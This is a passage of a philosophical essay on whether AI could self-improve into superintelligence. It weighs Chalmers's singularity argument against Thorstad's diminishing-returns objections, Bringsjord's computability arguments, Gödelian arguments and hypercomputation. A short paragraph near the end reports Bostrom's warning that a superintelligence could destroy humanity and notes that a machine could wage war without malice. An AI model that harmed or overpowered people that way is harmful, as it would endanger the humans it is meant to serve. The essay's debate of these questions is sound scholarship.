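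Knowing that one thing exceeds another also probably doesn't require a theory of the difference. People knew that boiling water was hotter than ice long before physicists explained heat. A beginner can learn from the results of games that a grandmaster plays better, without knowing why. Bringsjord and his co-authors ranked toddlers above the machines of 2012 without saying which functions toddlers compute. In all these cases, though, someone has observed both things, and nobody has observed AI+. Believers therefore need some criterion for recognizing AI+ if it arrives, which is much less than a theory.

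Bringsjord and his co-authors consider some criteria that believers might propose, such as beating every human at chess or on general tests of intelligence. They reply that AI research is already producing such machines and nobody regards them as a great leap beyond humans. They expected computers soon to coordinate the driving of every vehicle on the planet, and thought the core task "rather trivial". Vinge complained that people call milestones trivial only once machines have passed them. In any case, a traffic controller does one job, so it's a poor comparison for a machine that outscores everyone on a general test.

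One general account was in print five years before the chapter, which makes the authors' claim that the details cannot be found "anywhere" too strong. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to measure the intelligence of very different systems, from dogs to machines. In the words of Bennett (2025), they take intelligence to be "an ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

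Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that give rewards within fixed bounds. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. AI+ would be a machine with a higher total than any human. Nobody can calculate the exact total, because K is not computable, but the formula does state what the difference consists in. It even has roughly the form that Bringsjord and his co-authors wanted, since an agent here is a function from past experience to the next action.

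Believers may still be wrong to place minds on a single line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against doing so in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, which would make L(M) and Chalmers's three levels hard to apply. Other researchers still want a single measure. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) propose a "human-agnostic" test of superintelligence that examines how well a system compresses and predicts data. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that advanced chatbots can fail at such abstraction and prediction. This disagreement makes (P2) and (P3) harder to check, but it doesn't make belief in them a matter of faith.

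### Would AI go on to create AI+ and AI++?

A person who accepts (P1) can still doubt the other premises. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but argues against the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity at a regular rate from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold.

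Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware also seems to add little intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

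Thorstad finds Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis thin. Chalmers points out that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design what he did.

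The strength of these objections depends on how much growth the premises require. In mathematics, a singularity means infinite growth in finite time, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an exact condition for it. Let Tₙ be the time the nth generation of machines takes and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. There is a singularity if and only if the Tₙ add up to a finite total and the ΔAₙ add up to infinity. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into two years, so equal gains from each generation are enough for a singularity. If every generation takes a year, there is no singularity, however large the gains.

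(P3) doesn't require a singularity in this sense. At one generation a year, the hundredfold increase in Chalmers's example would take 49 years. Thorstad's doubts about ever-accelerating growth therefore don't undermine (P3), but his point about ideas becoming harder to find does, because every one of the 49 generations has to bring a 10 percent gain. (P2) is safer because it requires only a machine somewhat better than the most intelligent human, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people already know.

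Earlier forecasts show the risk of extending a growth curve. Fisher and Severini recall in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that self-improvement could make AI progress faster than exponential, but calls sustained growth at such a rate "a strong assumption" and notes that growth in finite natural systems typically flattens into an S-shaped curve.

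Some defenders have retreated to a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought co-wrote in reply to critics such as Thorstad, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis has much better support than a strong one and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but considers rapid, safety-relevant self-improvement credible. Davidson and his co-author also defend strong growth, using a model in which doubling the computing power doubles the number of AI researchers.

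A commenter on their draft objected that identical copies of one researcher would share the same blind spots. The co-author replied that a company that hires more people has to settle for less and less talented ones, whereas every copy of an imaginary engineer called Ava would be as good as the first. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". The data do not establish how fast such research would speed up. In the model, research accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. For linear programming, the corrected estimate runs from 0.82 to 2.42 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, which is consistent with either acceleration or slowdown.

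Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine already help improve AI. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* argues that they come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. It calls improving components under human direction "radically different" from a self-sustaining process, and compares creating such a process to making living cells from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have attempted for seventy years.

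Automating part of the research might also speed it up only a little. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75). Still, (P2) requires only a modest step beyond the human level, and the restated version has no deadline, so it looks more likely than not. Nobody has yet shown that the gains would continue through dozens of generations, so "counterbalanced" still seems a fair grade for (P3).

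## Does the theory of computation rule out an intelligence explosion?

Evidence about research productivity can only make (P3) more or less likely, but Bringsjord thinks mathematics settles the matter. In his 2022 interview with Mind Matters News, he called the Singularity mathematically impossible and said Kurt Gödel had thought so too. His reason was that "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level", which he described as an elementary fact that Turing knew well. "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle" uses this claim to argue against Chalmers.

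### The argument from M2 and M3

In his reply, Chalmers reconstructs the paper as using M2 for systems at the level of Turing machines and M3 for systems above it. Bringsjord points out in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* (2009) that neural networks and standard quantum computers compute exactly the functions that Turing machines compute, however efficient they are. Today's language models therefore belong to M2.

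Bringsjord's main argument is that M2 systems can never create M3 systems. Ordinary AI starts in M2 and AI++ would be in M3, so no series of systems that starts with ordinary AI, each creating the next, can reach AI++. One of Chalmers's premises must therefore be false: (P3) if AI+ would still be in M2, or (P2) if AI+ would have to be in M3. A secondary argument places humans in M3 and confines AI to M2, which means AI never reaches the human level and (P1) is false. The fideism chapter only supposed this placement in order to deny that (P1) is certain, but here Bringsjord needs it to be true.

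The objection is to the argument's premises, despite the word "logically" in the title. It relies on the argument being valid, because a false conclusion guarantees a false premise only in a valid argument. Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu also write in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the argument "certainly appears to be formally valid".

### What the theorem proves

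Suppose a program p₀ writes a program p₁, which writes p₂, and so on up to pₙ, which then answers whether a given program q ever halts. A single Turing machine can do all of this by keeping the current program's text on its tape, carrying out that program's steps, and switching to the new text whenever a program finishes writing its successor. If the chain answered every halting question correctly, this machine would too. No Turing machine can do that, so no such chain can either, however long it is.

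Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves a general version, which covers agents that rewrite their own evaluators and even their own methods of improvement. Lu also warns that observing that every program in the chain is an ordinary program is not enough to prove the result. The hard part is picking the right program for each question, and the simulation covers that because the simulating machine also does the picking.

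The proof assumes that the chain eventually gives a final answer. A machine that may revise its answer forever can do more. It first answers that q never halts, then runs q and changes its answer if q stops. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but nobody can tell in general whether an answer of "never halts" is final. Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold described such trial-and-error machines in 1965, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu count them as the first hypercomputers. An M2 system can carry out every step of this procedure. In this limited sense it can create an M3 system by never stopping, though the result would be of little use to anyone who needed an answer by a certain date.

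The word "create" raises more problems. The encyclopedia entry illustrates the theorem with a linear-bounded automaton, a Turing machine whose tape is only about as long as its input. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu write that it can't create a full Turing machine. But a Turing machine's table of rules is a finite text, and a linear-bounded automaton with enough room for that text can print it. It cannot run the table on a problem that needs more tape than the automaton has, but the printed table works if someone supplies the tape. Strictly speaking, every real computer is weaker than a Turing machine because its memory is finite, yet computers regularly help to build computers with larger memories.

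So the theorem limits what a machine can work out by itself, including by simulating its descendants. It doesn't limit what a machine can build with outside help, or what it can describe, since any printer can print the definition of an infinite-time Turing machine.

In the interview, Bringsjord answers that if machines could get past their ceiling by creating smarter machines and being credited with what those machines can do, theorems about ceilings would be meaningless. This doesn't follow. A person who can't lift a ton can build a crane that does, without getting any stronger.

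### How much room is there below the ceiling?

In his most damaging reply, Chalmers accepts the theorem but denies that it matters. He writes that intelligence "does not supervene on computational class", meaning that two systems in the same class can differ greatly in intelligence. If M2 contains humans, it contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the class, so AI+ and AI++ may be in it too.

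Bringsjord rejects the assumption about humans, but his own views commit him to a wide range of intelligence within M2. He and Govindarajulu write that, barring a catastrophe, AI will succeed in producing artificial animals. Since they restrict AI to the Turing level, they must think Turing-level systems can match animals, and a dog is much more intelligent than a fly.

The standard proof that the halting problem is unsolvable also gives a way to improve programs within M2. Suppose a program H answers some halting questions, always correctly, and gives no answer to the rest. The construction in the proof turns H into a program D, which does the opposite of what H answers and waits for as long as H gives no answer. When D is run on its own text, any answer from H would be false, so H gives none and D waits forever. The correct answer is therefore that D does not halt on its own text, but H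 can't give it. Adding this answer to H produces a program H′ that answers every question H answers and one more. These steps are mechanical, so an ordinary program can carry them out and then repeat them on H′.

In the interview, Bringsjord claims that if machines cannot change computational class, they can improve only by getting faster. This is false even for the halting problem, where his case is strongest, because H′ is better than H without being faster or leaving M2. The gain is only one extra question per generation, though, which is not much of an explosion.

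In Lu's more practical case, an agent can keep extending a table of answers to some computable problem and look answers up instead of working each one out again. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without limit, while its computational class stays the same. Lu concludes that the theorem leaves open how much AI development machines could automate and how fast their practical abilities could grow. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) makes the related point that a system needn't solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, because there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

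Bringsjord seems to have a more extreme event in mind than Chalmers does. In the interview, he describes reasoning that leads, in the limit, to a gap between machines and people that is "infinite in size". An infinite gap might well require a change of class, and the fideism chapter's requirement of a difference in computable functions fits this idea. Chalmers requires a large but finite gap for AI++.

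The main argument is weaker than it first appears. If humans are in M2, Chalmers's definitions allow AI++ to be in M2 too. If humans are in M3 and AI is confined to M2, the secondary argument already stops the chain at (P1), and the main argument adds nothing. The case against the Singularity therefore depends on the claims that humans exceed the Turing level and that AI can't.

### Could a Turing-level machine build something stronger?

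Chalmers also disputes the step from M2 to M3. He says the theorem excludes only creation that uses a system's internal resources plus digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, and an AI can observe and manipulate them, then the AI could follow computable instructions that lead, through those processes, to the assembly of a super-Turing machine.

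One such scheme, proposed by Gábor Etesi and István Németi, appears in the literature that Bringsjord cites in his 2009 paper. It uses the spacetime around a rotating black hole. A computer outside the hole runs a program forever and sends a signal if the program halts. In some solutions of general relativity, a traveler falling into the hole could receive signals from the computer's infinite future within a finite time, and so learn whether the program ever halts. Planning the traveler's route would take only ordinary computation, so the planner's computational class would not be an obstacle. Nobody knows whether the scheme is physically possible.

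Lu's theorem on outside resources fits this reply. An agent that can consult an external source can decide at most what is computable with that source's help. Even an agent that only forwards questions to the source can answer everything the source can, without any change to its own code.

It is also easy to leave M2. A factory run by computers could build a box that prints digits derived from radioactive decay. If decay is truly random, almost certainly no Turing machine could print the same endless sequence. The box would then literally exceed the Turing level, but it would have no intelligence.

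Chalmers's reply defeats the claim that M2 systems can never create M3 systems, but it gives no reason to expect them to. The reply depends on physics that nobody has found. A Turing-level builder would also have trouble checking the new device's answers. It could confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but it has no general way to confirm that a program never halts.

### Are human minds above the Turing level?

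Chalmers finds little reason to place humans in M3. He notes that Bringsjord doesn't argue for this in the paper and has elsewhere relied on Gödelian arguments, which Chalmers thinks fail. But Bringsjord has defended the claim for decades, at greatest length in *Superminds*, and not only with Gödelian arguments.

Gödelian arguments start from the first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, there is a true statement G(F) that F cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in the 1960s that a human can see that G(F) is true, and that therefore no machine equals a human mind. The usual objection is that a human can see only that G(F) is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that conditional as well.

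Penrose tried to repair the argument, and the encyclopedia entry reproduces the version he published in 1996. Let F contain every method of proof that humans could ever use. A mathematician supposes, without knowing, that "I am F" is true. If I am F, then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Then F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is also sound. So G(F′) is true, and F′ can't prove it. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to do the same. Therefore I am not F, and the same reasoning excludes every other system.

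The weak step is the mathematician's confidence that all human methods of proof are sound. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. On his page of papers on AI and computation, Chalmers calls Penrose's attempt "ultimately unsuccessful" but credits it with a novel argument that many commentators missed.

Bringsjord agrees that Penrose failed. He and Hong Xiao published "A Refutation of Penrose's Gödelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence" in 2000, and he then looked for better arguments. One, from 2006, uses the "busy beaver" function, which gives the largest number of strokes that a Turing machine with *n* states can leave on a blank tape before halting. No Turing machine can compute this function for every *n*. Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that people who have found the value for one *n* will eventually find it for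 the next, which would mean that human minds can compute the function. But people have found only the first few values, and a short program can print any finite list of values. Finding those few doesn't show that people could continue forever.

In 2004, Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas gave another argument, which is modal, meaning that it concerns what is possible and necessary. They argue from the premise that human minds possibly hypercompute to the conclusion that human minds do hypercompute. Critics can ask what "possibly" means here. If it means only that nobody has ruled out hypercomputing minds, the premise is too weak to support the conclusion, and if it means more, the premise needs its own argument.

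In the 2009 paper, Bringsjord also offered what he called empirical evidence. Descartes predicted that machines would never use language as people do or match the flexibility of human reason, and Bringsjord wrote that this prediction still stood. The part about language has not held up well. Bringsjord also noted that mathematicians reason about functions that no Turing machine can compute, and argued that they use notations Turing machines can't directly represent. In the interview, he made a similar point about infinite sets, which are too large to put into any algorithm.

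This confuses reasoning about a thing with being able to do what it does. Proofs about infinite sets and hypercomputers are themselves finite, and ordinary software can check them. Lu used the proof checker Lean to verify part of an argument that no Turing machine can perform a certain task. Bringsjord's own laboratory, RAIR Lab, lists a 2013 paper he wrote with two colleagues on "small steps toward hypercomputation" through machine verification of infinitary proofs, so he apparently doesn't think such reasoning is entirely beyond machines.

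William Rapaport, who wrote the "yes" side of the planned debate book *Will AI Succeed?*, puts the burden of proof on Bringsjord. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Since no such argument has won general acceptance, Rapaport concludes that there is "no known logical or mathematical reason" to think AI will fail. He sets physical limits aside and says only that intelligence is *probably* computable. Bringsjord could rightly answer that a proof can be sound without being accepted, but in sixty years logicians have not generally accepted any Gödelian argument about minds.

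### If humans are at M3, must AI stay at M2?

Even if Bringsjord is right about humans, Chalmers sees little reason to think AI must remain below them. As he told Penrose, engineers could exploit whatever natural processes support human intelligence, even uncomputable ones. He complains that Bringsjord simply assumes the resources for creating AI are at M2.

Biology suggests how this could happen. A genome is a finite text, and a computer can send a sequence of DNA letters to a machine that assembles them. If humans are natural M3 systems that grow from a cell with a human genome, then a Turing-level computer with the right laboratory could in principle start the growth of another. The computer wouldn't need to compute anything that the resulting person computes. One may not want to call a person made this way an AI, but the case refutes the idea that only an M3 system could create an M3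 system.

Bringsjord can avoid this objection by denying that human minds are natural systems, and he has argued that people are not physical. If he is right, engineers may have nothing to copy. This position is coherent, but it depends very little on the theory of computation. It depends mainly on a claim about the soul, or something like it, and a reader who rejects that claim has no reason to accept that machines will stay below humans.

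In their encyclopedia entry, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu are much more cautious than Bringsjord is in the interview. They mention the theorem only in a parenthesis and decline to judge the three premises. They discuss Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, and call its arrival the most vulnerable premise, but then suggest that "perhaps the Good-Chalmers argument provides a basis" for it. They also reject John Searle's reassurance that machines without consciousness can't be malicious. They write that a machine that can play chess can also play "the game of war", and that its lack of consciousness won't help its victims.

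### Wiedermann's hierarchy

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann reached a similar conclusion in 2012 by a different argument. According to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he argues that cognitive systems form an infinite hierarchy and that human-level intelligence lies no higher than Σ₂. Σ₂ is a class in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the pattern of "there is" and "for all" needed to state them. The halting problem is in Σ₁ because a program halts if *there is* a step at which it stops. A typical Σ₂ problem is whether *there is* an input on which a program is still running after *all* finite numbers of steps. Since Wiedermann's result is only an upper bound, it allows human intelligence to be above the Turing level but doesn't show that it is.

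Bringsjord maintains that a machine can't create anything in a higher class. Wiedermann argues instead that an AI that reached the human level would be unlikely to climb further, because many real problems are already infeasible for all but trivial inputs. This claim is more modest, and infeasibility does constrain any physical machine, but it constrains people as well. Chess programs beat every grandmaster by finding better moves, though not perfect ones. An AI could surpass humans at designing machines in the same way, without moving up Wiedermann's hierarchy.
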